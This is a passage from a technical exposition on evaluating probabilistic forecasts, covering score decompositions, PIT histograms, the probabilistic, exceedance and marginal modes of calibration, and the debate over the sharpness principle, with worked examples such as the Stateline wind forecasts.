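If the event is a good response to a drug, a doctor who relied on this forecast would treat both subgroups alike, even though the drug works for nearly everyone in one and hardly anyone in the other. A test that uses only forecasts and outcomes cannot detect this difference between the subgroups.

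DSC and the grouping loss add up to E d(G, Q_X), the amount by which the information in X could lower the score of the constant forecast. DSC is the part due to information the forecast retains, and the grouping loss is the part due to information it loses. In the Brier score example, DSC is 0 and the grouping loss is the full 0.16. For the noisy forecaster, if X consists of the true m and what she saw, the total is 0.347 nats, of which DSC is 0.144 and the grouping loss is 0.203.

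Recalibration replaces F with some function of F, so it can reduce MCB but can't recover information that F doesn't contain. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado checked this on simulated yes-or-no outcomes that depended on two features, with known true probabilities. They compared a logistic model with one feature, a logistic model with both, and a model whose output they had coarsened to a few values. Recalibration brought MCB close to zero for all three and left the grouping loss nearly unchanged. Using both features reduced the grouping loss substantially, and coarsening increased it.

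Recalibration is guaranteed to help only if Q is known. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado had to estimate Q for a real dataset of German credit applicants, using a separate part of the data. Recalibration improved the mean logarithmic score of a logistic regression from 0.73 to 0.55, but worsened that of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, from 0.52 to 0.63. So estimation error can outweigh the gain even for yes-or-no outcomes, where Q is a single number.

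The grouping loss is even harder to measure on real data, because it requires the distribution of Y given all the features. One option is to approximate this distribution, Q_X, with a very flexible model. Another is to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss, as Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) propose in *Beyond calibration*.

### Levels of information

The set X was a choice, and someone else might measure more features. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado generalise the split to any chain of information levels, each containing everything in the one before. Let A contain at least the forecast, and let B contain at least A. Then

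E S(F, Y) = E d(F, Q_A) + E d(Q_A, Q_B) + E H(Q_B),

where Q_A and Q_B are the distributions of Y given A and given B. Each further level splits the last term again. They state the result for finitely many classes, but the proof only repeats the averaging argument above, so it carries over to numerical outcomes whenever the terms are finite.

So "irreducible" always means irreducible at a given level of information. The ideal forecaster's expected CRPS of 0.564 is irreducible for someone who knows m, but someone who also knew the difference between Y and m would know the outcome and could score zero. Going from knowing nothing to knowing m lowers the expected CRPS by 0.234, and going from knowing m to knowing Y lowers it by another 0.564. Together these gains equal UNC.

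The first level has to contain the forecast itself. If it contains less, F varies among the cases that the evaluator groups together, and the first step of the derivation fails. As an extreme case, suppose the evaluator conditions on nothing and uses N(0, 2) as the recalibrated version of the ideal forecast. The ideal forecast's logarithmic score minus that of N(0, 2) is 1.419 − 1.766 = −0.347, but miscalibration cannot be negative. Wide bins in a reliability diagram cause a milder version of this problem.

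More information can't reduce DSC. Bröcker proves this using DeGroot and Fienberg's definition of "better informed". They call forecaster 1 sufficient for forecaster 2 if she could produce forecasts statistically equivalent to forecaster 2's by adding suitable randomness to her own. Her DSC is then at least as large as forecaster 2's under every proper score. Her total score may still be worse, because her MCB may be larger.

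Combining forecasts also changes the level of information and can destroy calibration. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado describe two forecasters who each say 25% or 75%, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both say 25%, always happens when both say 75%, and happens half the time when they disagree. Each forecaster is calibrated on her own. For example, when the first says 25%, the second says 25% or 75% equally often, so the event happens 25% of the time, the average of 0% and 50%.

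The average of their two forecasts is not calibrated, because the event never happens when the average is 25%. Its Brier score is still better than either forecaster's. Each forecaster has an MCB of 0 and a DSC of 0.0625, which gives a score of 0.1875. The average has an MCB of 0.031 but a DSC of 0.125, which gives a score of 0.156. The average keeps all the useful information in the two forecasts, and recalibrating it by replacing 25% with 0% and 75% with 100% would lower its score to 0.125.

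## Probabilistic, exceedance and marginal calibration in Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery

An evaluator can check where each outcome fell within its own forecast distribution, even when forecasts repeat too rarely for her to group outcomes by forecast. The probability integral transform, or PIT, is the value F(Y) that the forecast distribution function F takes at the outcome Y. If the forecast was N(20, 4) and the temperature was 22 degrees, the PIT value is 0.84, because the forecast gave an 84% probability to temperatures of at most 22 degrees.

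If every forecast is continuous and matches the true distribution, the PIT values are uniform between 0 and 1. A PIT value below p means the outcome fell below the forecast's p-quantile, which happens with probability p. One histogram can therefore combine the PIT values from all cases, and it should be flat however much the forecasts differ. In 1984, Dawid proposed checking for uniformity. Diebold and colleagues popularised the histogram in 1998, and it became the usual test of forecast distributions.

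Gneiting and colleagues open their 2007 paper with four forecasters whose histograms all look flat, although only one of them is ideal. Two of them are the ideal and climatological forecasters of the earlier example, who issue N(m, 1) and N(0, 2) for an outcome that follows N(m, 1). The other two see m but misuse it:

- The unfocused forecaster tosses a coin to choose s = 1 or s = −1, and issues an equal mixture of N(m, 1) and N(m + s, 1).
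- Hamill's forecaster hands each task at random to one of three students. One always issues N(m + ½, 1), another N(m − ½, 1), and the third N(m, 1.69).

The last forecaster is named after the meteorologist Hamill, who warned in *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts* (2001) that unreliable forecasts can produce a flat histogram. In 10,000 simulated cases, the 90% prediction intervals of all four forecasters contained between 89.5% and 90.7% of the outcomes, and their 50% intervals contained between 50.1% and 51.3%.

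### Three modes of calibration

To explain this, Gneiting and colleagues distinguish three ways forecasts can agree with reality. For each forecast t = 1, 2, …, the forecaster picks a distribution Fₜ, and the outcome is drawn at random from the true distribution Gₜ, which is N(mₜ, 1) in the simulation. The forecaster has no information about the outcome beyond what Gₜ already reflects, and all distribution functions are continuous and strictly increasing.

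| Mode of calibration | Condition as the number of cases T grows |
|---|---|
| Probabilistic | (1/T) Σ Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(p)) → p for every p between 0 and 1 |
| Exceedance | (1/T) Σ Gₜ⁻¹(Fₜ(x)) → x for every x |
| Marginal | (1/T) Σ Fₜ(x) and (1/T) Σ Gₜ(x) have the same limit for every x |

Probabilistic calibration concerns quantiles such as Fₜ⁻¹(0.9), the level that the forecaster gives the outcome a 90% probability of staying under. The true probability that the outcome stays under it is Gₜ(Fₜ⁻¹(0.9)). That probability can be too high in some cases and too low in others, as long as it averages 90%.

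Exceedance calibration starts from a threshold x instead. The forecaster gives the outcome a probability Fₜ(x) of being at most x. The quantile of the true distribution at that probability equals x if the forecaster is right and differs from x otherwise. Exceedance calibration requires these quantiles to average x over many cases.

Marginal calibration requires the average forecast distribution to match the overall distribution of outcomes. If 14% of outcomes lie below some threshold, the forecast probabilities of lying below it should average 14%. In meteorological terms, the forecast climate equals the actual climate. The condition also requires a stable climate, so that the averages converge to a proper distribution.

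All three conditions average over the whole record, so errors in different cases can cancel. Auto-calibration is stricter because it lets errors cancel only among cases with the same forecast.

### How errors cancel

No mode implies another, and Gneiting and colleagues give an example of each of the eight possible combinations:

| True distribution | Forecast | Probabilistic | Exceedance | Marginal |
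|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(m, 1) | N(m, 1), ideal | yes | yes | yes |
| N(t, 1), with t the number of the case | N(t, 1) | yes | yes | no |
| N(m, 1) | N(0, 2), climatological | yes | no | yes |
| N(m, 1) | equal mixture of N(m, 1) and N(m + s, 1), unfocused | yes | no | no |
| N(m, 1) | N(−m, 1), sign-reversed | no | yes | yes |
| N(m, 1) | N(m + s, 1), mean-biased | no | yes | no |
| N(m, 1) | N(0, 2) or N(−m, 1) at random, mixed | no | no | yes |
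| N(0, 1) | N(1, 1) | no | no | no |

In the second row even a perfect forecaster lacks marginal calibration, because the mean climbs forever and there is no stable climate to match.

The unfocused forecaster shows how exact the cancelling can be. When s = 1, the median of her forecast is m + ½, and the outcome falls below it with probability 69.1%. When s = −1 her median is m − ½, and the probability is 30.9%. The average is 50%, as it should be for a median. The same happens at every other level. Let Φ be the standard normal distribution function. When s = 1, her forecast probability for outcomes up to m + x is

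p = ½(Φ(x) + Φ(x − 1)).

When s = −1, she gives probability p to outcomes up to m + x − 1. So her p-quantile is m + x half the time and m + x − 1 the other half. The true probabilities that the outcome falls below these values are Φ(x) and Φ(x − 1), which average to p.

She lacks marginal calibration because her average forecast is too spread out, with a variance of 2.5 against 2 for the outcomes. For example, 14.4% of outcomes lie below −1.5, but she gives this event an average probability of 17.2%.

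The unfocused forecaster has no counterpart for yes-or-no events. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, prove that for two possible outcomes a uniform PIT, suitably defined for distributions with jumps, is equivalent to ordinary calibration. For numerical outcomes, auto-calibrated forecasts still have uniform PIT values, but forecasts with uniform PIT values need not be auto-calibrated, as the unfocused forecaster shows.

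The climatological forecaster fails the exceedance condition. Her probability for outcomes up to x is Φ(x/√2), and the N(m, 1) quantile at this probability is m + x/√2. Since m averages zero, the quantiles average x/√2 rather than the required x. At a threshold of 2, for example, the average is about 1.41. It is odd for an auto-calibrated forecaster to fail a calibration test, and this counts against exceedance calibration as a general requirement.

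The sign-reversed forecaster, by contrast, is exceedance calibrated. The corresponding value for her is x + 2m, which averages x. She is also marginally calibrated, because −m has the same distribution as m. But her 90% prediction intervals contain only 54% of the outcomes, so a check of the PIT values would show that she is not probabilistically calibrated.

### Hamill's forecaster

Hamill's forecaster is not quite probabilistically calibrated. Let z be the p-quantile of the standard normal distribution. The outcome falls below the three students' p-quantiles with probabilities Φ(z + ½), Φ(z − ½) and Φ(1.3z), where 1.3 is the standard deviation that the third student uses. Averaging them gives

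⅓(Φ(z + ½) + Φ(z − ½) + Φ(1.3z)) = p + ε(p),

and Gneiting and colleagues report that the error ε(p) never exceeds 0.0032 in either direction. It comes closest to this limit near p = 0.03 and p = 0.97. At p = 0.97, the three probabilities are 99.1%, 91.6% and 99.3%, which average 96.7%.

The error is small because the students' faults offset each other. The two who shift their forecasts sideways get too many outcomes in the tails, and the third, whose forecasts are too wide, gets too few. In a histogram with 20 bins and 10,000 cases, the expected count in the top bin is about 528 instead of 500. Chance typically moves the count by about 22, so the excess would be hard to notice by eye.

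She fails the other two conditions more clearly. Exceedance calibration requires each threshold x to map to itself on average, but under her forecasts it maps to 12x/13. She also fails marginal calibration because her average forecast, like the unfocused forecaster's, is too spread out.

### Checking calibration without knowing the truth

The definitions refer to Gₜ, which evaluators never observe. Gneiting and colleagues replace it with the outcome's step function, which the CRPS also uses. The probabilistic condition then requires that, for every p, a share p of the PIT values be at most p. They prove that, if the outcomes are not too strongly dependent over time, this condition holds in the long run exactly when the forecasts are probabilistically calibrated. A similar theorem holds for marginal calibration.

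The replacement doesn't work for exceedance calibration, because the condition uses the quantiles of Gₜ, and a step function has the same quantile, the outcome itself, at every level. The average would therefore be the mean outcome for every x. Machete (2011), in *Early Warning with Calibrated and Sharper Probabilistic Forecasts*, likewise finds no empirical way to assess exceedance calibration, which leaves it as a theoretical notion.

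The PIT histogram is the main tool for probabilistic calibration, and 10 or 20 bins are generally enough. With few cases, a plot of the cumulative distribution of the PIT values is better. Departures from flatness give hints about what is wrong:

- A U shape often means that the forecasts are too narrow, so that too many outcomes land in the tails.
- A hump in the middle means that the forecasts are too wide.
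- A triangle, rising or falling from one end to the other, means that the forecasts are biased.

Gneiting and Ranjan drew histograms of the PIT values for 10,000 forecasts N(m, σ²). The histogram was U-shaped with σ = 0.75, flat with σ = 1 and hump-shaped with σ = 1.25. The corresponding 90% intervals contain 78%, 90% and 96% of outcomes. Gneiting and Ranjan also summarize the PIT values by their variance, which is 1/12 for a uniform distribution, higher if the forecasts are too narrow and lower if they are too wide.

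A histogram's shape only hints at what is wrong with the forecasts. Hamill pointed out that a U shape can also come from conditional bias, where forecasts are too high in some situations and too low in others. The sign-reversed forecaster's histogram, for example, has a pronounced U shape, although her forecasts have exactly the right variance. Widening them would flatten the histogram without correcting the sign error.

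For forecasts that consist of several model runs, weather centres use a rank histogram, or Talagrand diagram, which is similar to the PIT histogram. They sort the runs and record the rank of the actual outcome among them. The histogram of these ranks should also be flat. If a forecast distribution has jumps, the evaluator draws the PIT value at random within the jump. For example, if a forecast gives a 30% probability of no rain and the day is dry, she draws a number between 0 and 0.3.

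For marginal calibration, Gneiting and colleagues propose plotting the average forecast distribution function minus the observed distribution function at every threshold. If the forecasts are marginally calibrated, the curve fluctuates slightly around zero. In the simulation, the curves of the ideal and climatological forecasters did so, while those of the other two strayed far from zero. A second version of the plot shows the difference between the quantiles of the two distributions. For the other two forecasters, this difference rose from negative to positive, which indicates that their average forecast distributions were too spread out.

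### Sharpness subject to calibration

The marginal calibration plot identifies two of the forecasters as non-ideal, but the climatological forecaster passes both tests. She differs from the ideal forecaster in the width of her forecasts. Gneiting and colleagues therefore propose maximizing the sharpness of the forecast distributions subject to calibration, and conjecture that this aim is equivalent to making ideal forecasts.

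They measure sharpness by the average width of the central prediction intervals. When widths vary a lot from case to case, they add a sharpness diagram, which shows box plots of the widths. Finally, they compute proper scores, which reward calibration and sharpness together and can rank forecasters. The four forecasters did as follows:

| Forecaster | 50% coverage | 90% coverage | 50% width | 90% width | CRPS | Logarithmic score |
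|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 90.0% | 1.35 | 3.29 | 0.56 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 90.7% | 1.91 | 4.65 | 0.78 | 1.75 |
| Unfocused | 50.1% | 90.1% | 1.52 | 3.68 | 0.63 | 1.53 |
| Hamill's | 50.9% | 89.5% | 1.49 | 3.62 | 0.61 | 1.52 |

The coverage figures hardly differ, but the widths and both scores put the forecasters in the same order: ideal, Hamill's, unfocused, climatological.

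Forecasters still follow this principle. *Radar Maxima* (2025), on forecasts of heavy precipitation, states it as the objective of probabilistic forecasting, but uses "sharpness" to mean how much the forecast probabilities vary. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025) treats probabilistic calibration as necessary but not sufficient, because it doesn't penalise forecasts that are too diffuse to be useful.

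The paper offers a diagnostic procedure but doesn't decompose the loss. The evaluator examines a PIT histogram, a marginal calibration curve, the widths of prediction intervals and a score, but no equation expresses the score as a sum of the other three. The paper mentions that the Brier score at each threshold has a calibration part and a refinement part, but it doesn't calculate them.

For these four forecasters, the three terms of the CRPS can be worked out exactly, and they change the picture. Suppose the unfocused forecaster issues a mixture centred on c. A user who sees it can't tell whether m is c − ½ and the coin gave s = 1, or m is c + ½ and it gave s = −1. So the forecast hides part of what the forecaster knew. The recalibrated forecast has the same two components, with more weight on the one nearer zero, because values of m near zero are more common. Hamill's first two students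 hide m in the same way. The expected values are:

| Forecaster | MCB | DSC | UNC | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.234 | 0.798 | 0.564 |
| Climatological | 0 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Unfocused | 0.014 | 0.180 | 0.798 | 0.632 |
| Hamill's | 0.014 | 0.198 | 0.798 | 0.614 |

The unfocused forecaster scores 0.068 worse than the ideal one. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.014 of this, and lost information for the other 0.054. The forecaster is therefore somewhat miscalibrated despite the flat histograms, but less than one might expect from the bias in every forecast.

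### Is the example realistic?

Mitchell and Wallis (2011), in *Evaluating density forecasts*, object that the four forecasters provide weak support for the argument. The simulated cases are independent of one another, whereas economists mostly forecast time series, in which each value depends on earlier ones. For time series, evaluators also test whether the PIT values are independent over time. Mitchell and Wallis construct a time-series example in which existing methods distinguish the competing forecasts, and conclude that sharpness is unnecessary as an extra criterion.

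In *Evaluating Density Forecasts: A Comment*, Tsyplakov (2011) replies with a time series on which these tests fail. Each value is nearly determined by the previous one, but the rule is so complicated that ordinary tests find no dependence. The marginal distribution is N(0, 1), so a forecaster who always issues N(0, 1) passes these tests. A forecaster who knows the rule can issue a normal distribution with a much smaller variance. If that variance is 0.01, her expected CRPS is a tenth of the other forecaster's, so comparing mean scores immediately reveals the difference. Tsyplakov agrees with Mitchell and Wallis that a separate sharpness criterion is somewhat redundant, since a proper score already accounts for sharpness.

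*A Strategic Predictive Distribution for Tests of Probabilistic Calibration* (Taylor, 2020) describes an even more extreme forecaster. Each day she draws a number u at random between 0 and 1, then gives probability u to an impossibly low value and 1 − u to an impossibly high one. The outcome always lies between the two, so its PIT value is u. Her PIT values are therefore uniform and independent for any data, and they also pass the standard tests for time series.

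The other tools in the 2007 paper would immediately show that her forecasts are bad. Her forecast probability of staying below any attainable threshold averages ½, so the marginal calibration plot would be far from zero, and her expected CRPS is a third of the distance between the two impossible values. Taylor concedes that looking at the forecasts would usually be enough to spot the problem. But evaluators who compare many methods on many series often don't look, and some use calibration tests alone. Taylor proposes testing whether the transformed PIT values are related to the forecast median. For this forecaster they are, because a large u puts the median at the low value.

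### Wind speeds at Stateline

Gneiting and colleagues tried their procedure on real forecasts for the Stateline wind energy centre, on the border of Oregon and Washington. The aim was to predict the hourly average wind speed two hours ahead. From May to November 2003, each of three methods produced 5,136 forecast distributions:

- Persistence takes the latest wind speed as its central forecast. To get a distribution, it adds the 19 most recent errors of this simple rule.
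- The autoregressive method removes the daily cycle, predicts what remains from its own recent values, and issues a normal distribution. It moves any probability of negative speeds to zero.
- The regime-switching space-time method, which Gneiting, Larson and colleagues (2004) developed in *Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting at the Stateline Wind Energy Center*, also uses measurements from two nearby towers. It identifies the current weather regime and fits a separate model for each.

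The results were as follows, with widths and errors in metres per second:

| Method | 50% coverage | 90% coverage | 50% width | 90% width | CRPS | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 50.9% | 89.2% | 2.63 | 7.51 | 1.20 | 1.61 |
| Autoregressive | 55.6% | 90.4% | 2.74 | 6.55 | 1.12 | 1.53 |
| Regime-switching | 51.2% | 88.4% | 2.20 | 5.31 | 0.97 | 1.34 |

The PIT histograms looked flat for persistence and the regime-switching method, but the histogram for the autoregressive method had a hump. Its 50% intervals accordingly contained too many outcomes. With two-hour-ahead forecasts, PIT values one hour apart may be correlated even if the forecasts are ideal, but those further apart should not be. The autoregressive method's PIT values were correlated at gaps of up to five hours, which suggested that the wind was more predictable at some times than at others and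 that the model ignored this. A version with a changing variance improved the forecasts.

None of the three forecasts was marginally calibrated at low wind speeds. Speeds below 1 metre per second almost never occurred, yet the forecasts gave positive probability to a speed of exactly zero. Gneiting and colleagues traced this to how they had cut off the normal distributions at zero. Truncating the distributions instead, which spreads the probability below zero over the positive speeds, improved the regime-switching method slightly but consistently.

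The regime-switching method was clearly the sharpest, with intervals about 20% shorter than those of the autoregressive method. Persistence was sharper than the autoregressive method at the 50% level but less sharp at the 90% level. Machete criticises interval widths partly because the ranking can depend on the level chosen, and prefers to measure sharpness by the entropy of the forecast density.

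The regime-switching method had the best CRPS, followed by the autoregressive method and then persistence. The regime-switching method beat the autoregressive one in all seven months, which would happen with probability 1/128 if the two were equally good. It also had the lowest Brier score at every threshold. The absolute errors of the single-valued forecasts gave the same overall ranking, though persistence did slightly better than the autoregressive method in November.

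Gneiting and colleagues also judge the regime-switching method the best calibrated, based on its histogram and marginal calibration plot. This is less clear than its lead in sharpness, because its 90% coverage was the furthest of the three from the target. Second place depends on how strictly one interprets "subject to calibration". Taylor argues that, on this principle, a method that fails a calibration test should be ruled out. That would eliminate the autoregressive method, which has a humped histogram, and put persistence second, although it has the worst score. Gneiting and colleagues use the CRPS to choose between the two.

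## How sharpness differs from discrimination, and when the sharpest calibrated forecast is the best

A forecaster can make her forecasts sharper without learning anything, by narrowing her predictive distributions. This can't raise her discrimination (DSC), which depends on how the outcomes differ from one forecast to another. Preferring the sharpest of several calibrated forecasters therefore makes sense only if calibration stops them from narrowing their distributions at will, and some kinds of calibration do not.

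The literature uses "sharpness" for three different quantities. Gneiting and colleagues use it for the concentration of the forecast distributions, which doesn't depend on outcomes. Tsyplakov also uses it for the refinement term in Sanders's decomposition of the Brier score, and Bröcker notes that his resolution term, which is DSC, is also called the "sharpness term". Refinement and DSC both depend on outcomes. Here, "sharpness" always means concentration.

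### The same knowledge at different widths

In the running example, m comes from N(0, 1) and the outcome Y from N(m, 1). Suppose a forecaster sees m and issues N(m, s²), with a standard deviation s of her own choosing. Anyone can read m off the centre of her forecast, so the recalibrated forecast is N(m, 1) whatever s is. Under the logarithmic score, DSC is therefore 0.347 nats for every s. The entropy of her forecast, which is lower for sharper forecasts, is 1.419 + ln s. Her miscalibration is

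MCB = ln s + 1/(2s²) − ½.

The table compares three values of s with the sign-reversed and climatological forecasters. UNC is 1.766 in every row.

| Forecast | Forecast entropy | MCB | DSC | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N(m, 0.25), s = 0.5 | 0.726 | 0.807 | 0.347 | 2.226 |
| N(m, 1), ideal | 1.419 | 0 | 0.347 | 1.419 |
| N(m, 4), s = 2 | 2.112 | 0.318 | 0.347 | 1.737 |
| N(−m, 1), sign-reversed | 1.419 | 2 | 0.347 | 3.419 |
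| N(0, 2), climatological | 1.766 | 0 | 0 | 1.766 |

The sharpest forecast, N(m, 0.25), scores worse than the climatological one. N(m, 4) is less sharp than the climatological forecast but scores slightly better, because its information about m outweighs its excessive width. The sign-reversed forecast is as sharp as the ideal one and carries the same information, but its MCB is 2 nats.

An example from economics shows how easily one can confuse sharpness with discrimination. Machete compared 44 Bank of England forecasts of retail price inflation at each horizon with the overall distribution of inflation. From four quarters ahead, every forecast had a higher entropy than the overall distribution, and he concluded that this undermined the forecasts' value. That doesn't follow, because N(m, 4) also has a higher entropy than the overall distribution N(0, 2) and is still the better forecast. Machete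 then rescaled the Bank's forecasts and mixed them with the overall distribution, which raised the share of forecasts sharper than the overall distribution from 30% to about 75% at three quarters ahead. But the new forecasts were functions of the old ones, so they could not contain any more information about particular quarters.

### Forecast entropy plus a remainder

Machete observes, correctly, that the traditional decompositions contain no sharpness term. He therefore writes the expected logarithmic score as the entropy of the forecast, which he calls sharpness, plus whatever is left over, which he calls calibration:

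E S(F, Y) = E H(F) + remainder.

The equation is true by construction, but the remainder is not a valid measure of calibration. For N(m, 4) it is 1.737 − 2.112 = −0.375, and miscalibration can't be negative. The remainder can also be zero for a forecast with obvious faults. The mean of N(m + 1, 2) is always one unit too high, and its variance is always too large. Its expected score and entropy are both 1.766, so the remainder is zero, but its MCB is 0.347.

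The valid two-term form is E S(F, Y) = MCB + E H(Q), where Q is the recalibrated forecast. Setting the two expressions equal gives

remainder = MCB + E H(Q) − E H(F).

The entropy H(F) is the loss a forecaster expects if she believes her own forecast, so the remainder is her actual average loss minus the loss she expected. It helps detect overconfidence or excessive caution, but it can be far from MCB even for yes-or-no events. The forecaster who gave rain a 20% or 80% chance, when the observed frequencies were 30% and 70%, had a mean Brier score of 0.22. Her forecast entropy was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the remainder was 0.06, six times her MCB of 0.01.

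### Why auto-calibration makes sharpness informative

If a forecast is auto-calibrated, Q equals F and the remainder vanishes. Tsyplakov uses this fact to prove a version of the sharpness principle. Take all the cases with the same forecast F. Under auto-calibration, the outcomes in those cases follow F, so their expected score is S(F, F), which is H(F) by definition. Averaging over all forecasts gives

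E S(F, Y) = E H(F).

An auto-calibrated forecaster's expected loss equals the average entropy of her forecasts, E H(F), which in turn equals UNC − DSC. Two auto-calibrated forecasters of the same outcome face the same UNC, so the sharper one has both the lower expected loss and the higher DSC.

The principle also requires that the sharpest forecast be the ideal one. Suppose that several forecasters have the same information A, and let Q_A be the distribution of Y given A. Scoring F separately in each state of A gives E S(F, Y) = E d(F, Q_A) + E H(Q_A). If F is auto-calibrated, the left-hand side is E H(F), so

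E H(F) − E H(Q_A) = E d(F, Q_A).

A divergence is never negative, so no auto-calibrated forecast that uses only A can be sharper than Q_A. If the score is strictly proper, no other such forecast is as sharp as Q_A. In the running example, the climatological forecast is 0.347 nats less sharp than the ideal one.

### Each score has its own measure of sharpness

The proof works only if one measures sharpness by the entropy of the score in use. Interval widths, the usual practical measure, can rank two forecasts in the opposite order even when both are auto-calibrated.

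Suppose that 95% of days are calm, with outcomes uniform between −1 and 1, and 5% are stormy, with outcomes uniform between −20 and 20. The ideal forecaster knows which kind of day is coming. Her central 90% interval is 1.8 wide on calm days and 36 wide on stormy days, for an average of 3.51. The climatological forecaster issues the mixture of the two distributions every day, and her central 90% interval is only 1.89 wide. It contains 94.5% of outcomes on calm days and 4.7% on stormy days, which averages to exactly 90% over all days.

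The ideal forecaster has a lower, and therefore better, expected CRPS than the forecaster who knows nothing about the day ahead (0.65 against 0.79), and a lower expected logarithmic score (0.84 against 1.02). Yet the uninformed forecaster is sharper when sharpness is measured by average interval width. Width ranks the two wrongly because, unlike entropy, it is not concave. Mixing two distributions can produce an interval narrower than the average of the original two.

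Variance is a better measure of sharpness because the squared error of the forecast mean is a proper score, and variance is its entropy. Among auto-calibrated forecasts with the same information, the ideal forecast therefore has the lowest average variance. But that score depends only on the forecast's mean, so variance may rank two imperfect forecasters differently from the CRPS or the logarithmic score.

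Machete prefers Shannon entropy to variance and interval width as a measure of sharpness, and he points out that distributions with the same variance can differ in entropy. For instance, a mixture of two normal distributions has lower entropy than a single normal distribution with the same variance. His argument is sound for someone who uses the logarithmic score. For the CRPS, the matching measure of sharpness is half the expected distance between two independent draws from the forecast.

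The choice of score can reverse a ranking even when both forecasters are calibrated. Bröcker thought this plausible for forecasters neither of whom is sufficient for the other, and yes-or-no events provide an easy example. Suppose it rains on half of all days. Anna says 20% or 80% every day, equally often. Beth knows the answer on 30% of days, when she says 0% or 100%, and says 50% on the rest. Both are auto-calibrated:

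| Forecaster | Average Brier entropy | Average logarithmic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| Beth | 0.175 | 0.485 |

Anna is sharper and better than Beth under the Brier score, but the logarithmic score reverses both rankings. Which of them is sharper therefore depends on the score.

### The conjecture of 2007

Gneiting and colleagues proposed the principle without specifying auto-calibration. They conjectured, in deliberately loose terms, that issuing ideal forecasts and maximizing sharpness subject to calibration are equivalent goals, and they offered two readings. On the strong reading, a sufficiently demanding kind of calibration forces the forecasts to approach the ideal ones. One example is requiring probabilistic, exceedance and marginal calibration in many subsequences of the cases as well as overall. On the weak reading, sufficiently calibrated forecasts are at least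 as spread out as the ideal ones.

Even the weak reading fails if "calibrated" means only probabilistically calibrated, as they showed with a counterexample. Suppose there are two kinds of case, equally common. The outcome follows G₁ = N(0, 1) in a wide case and G₂ = N(0, 1/16) in a narrow case, so the standard deviations are 1 and 0.25. The forecaster issues

F₁(x) = ½(G₁(x) + G₂(x/a)) and F₂(x) = F₁(ax).

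With a = 2, F₁ is an equal mixture of normal distributions with standard deviations 1 and 0.5, and F₂ is the same curve shrunk to half its width. If x is the p-quantile of F₁, then x/2 is the p-quantile of F₂. The outcome falls below these quantiles with probabilities G₁(x) and G₂(x/2), whose average is F₁(x) = p. So the forecaster is probabilistically calibrated, but she is sharper than the truth:

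| Case | True variance | Forecast variance |
|---|---|---|
| Wide | 1 | 0.625 |
| Narrow | 0.0625 | 0.156 |
| Sum | 1.06 | 0.78 |

Her forecasts are too narrow in the wide case and too wide in the narrow case. These errors cancel in the PIT histogram but not in the loss. Her forecasts are sharper than the ideal forecaster's, with an average entropy under the CRPS of 0.326 against 0.353, but her expected CRPS is worse, at 0.361 against 0.353. An evaluator who checked the PIT histogram and then chose the sharper forecaster would therefore choose the worse one. A marginal calibration plot would have exposed the problem, because the average forecast has a variance of 0.39, while the outcomes have an overall variance of 0.53.

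Marginal calibration alone is no safer. In an example that Machete credits to Gneiting, the outcome is always uniform between 0 and 1. The forecaster divides this range into equal slices, picks one at random, and forecasts a uniform distribution over it. The average of her forecasts matches the true distribution exactly. But with ten slices, each forecast has a hundredth of the true variance, and nine outcomes in ten fall where she gave them zero probability. Exceedance calibration fails too. For the same outcomes, a forecaster who alternates between uniform forecasts on the lower and upper halves of the range is exceedance calibrated, though each forecast has only a quarter of the true variance.

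Another of Machete's examples shows that whether a forecaster is sharper than the true distribution can depend on the measure of sharpness. The outcome is again uniform between 0 and 1. One forecast gives probability ½ to the interval from 0 to ⅓ and ½ to the rest, spread evenly within each part. The next forecast is its mirror image. Together they are probabilistically calibrated. Each forecast has a variance of 0.0856, above the true distribution's 0.0833, so the forecasts are less sharp by that measure. Their Shannon entropy is −0.059, below the true distribution's value of zero, so they are sharper by that one. The entropy of the CRPS is 1/6 for the forecasts and for the true distribution, which makes them equally sharp.

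Gneiting and colleagues proved the weak reading for a forecaster who issues the same distribution F in every case. If that forecaster is probabilistically calibrated, the variance of F is at least the average variance of the true distributions. This holds because calibration forces a constant forecast to equal the average of the true distributions, and the variance of that average is the mean of the true variances plus the variance of the true means. The variance of F therefore equals the average true variance only if all the true means are the same. Gneiting and colleagues did not know whether a forecaster with varying forecasts could be both probabilistically and marginally calibrated and still be sharper than the ideal one.

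### Attempts to rescue it

Pal (2009), in *On a conjectured sharpness principle for probabilistic forecasting with calibration*, claimed to extend this theorem to all probabilistically calibrated forecasters, but the counterexample with variances of 0.78 and 1.06 contradicts the claim. The proof treats the PIT value of a randomly drawn case as independent of which case was drawn. In the counterexample the two are dependent, because PIT values near 0 or 1 come more often from the wide case, where the forecast is too narrow.

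Pal (2010), in *Amendments and Corrections*, corrected the note, and Machete describes a counterexample by Pal that is simpler than the original. One outcome is the larger of two draws from an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the next is the smaller of two draws from an exponential distribution with mean ½. Each time, the forecaster issues the distribution of a single draw. Her PIT values are the larger of one pair of uniform numbers and the smaller of another, so they are uniform when pooled. But her variances sum to 1.25, which is less than the true total of 1.31.

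Pal remarked in his original note that a decomposition of the score would be "the most complete version of a sharpness principle that one can desire", but he did not see how to get one in the framework of 2007. Tsyplakov solved this by changing the framework. He argues that calibration is about conditioning, which the 2007 definitions do not emphasise enough. Conditioning on the forecast rules out the cancelling that all the counterexamples rely on. In the counterexample with normal distributions, for instance, every outcome with the forecast F₁ comes from N(0, 1) rather than from F₁, so the forecaster is not auto-calibrated.

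Mitchell and Wallis consider sharpness unnecessary as an extra criterion and would rather test whether the PIT values are independent over time as well as uniform. This is a strong requirement when the forecaster uses only the past of the series itself. But forecasters usually have other data, and then, as Tsyplakov points out, uniform and independent PIT values no longer guarantee an ideal forecast. This is the case in the running example, where m isn't part of the past of Y. The climatological forecaster's PIT values are uniform and independent, even though she uses none of the information in m.

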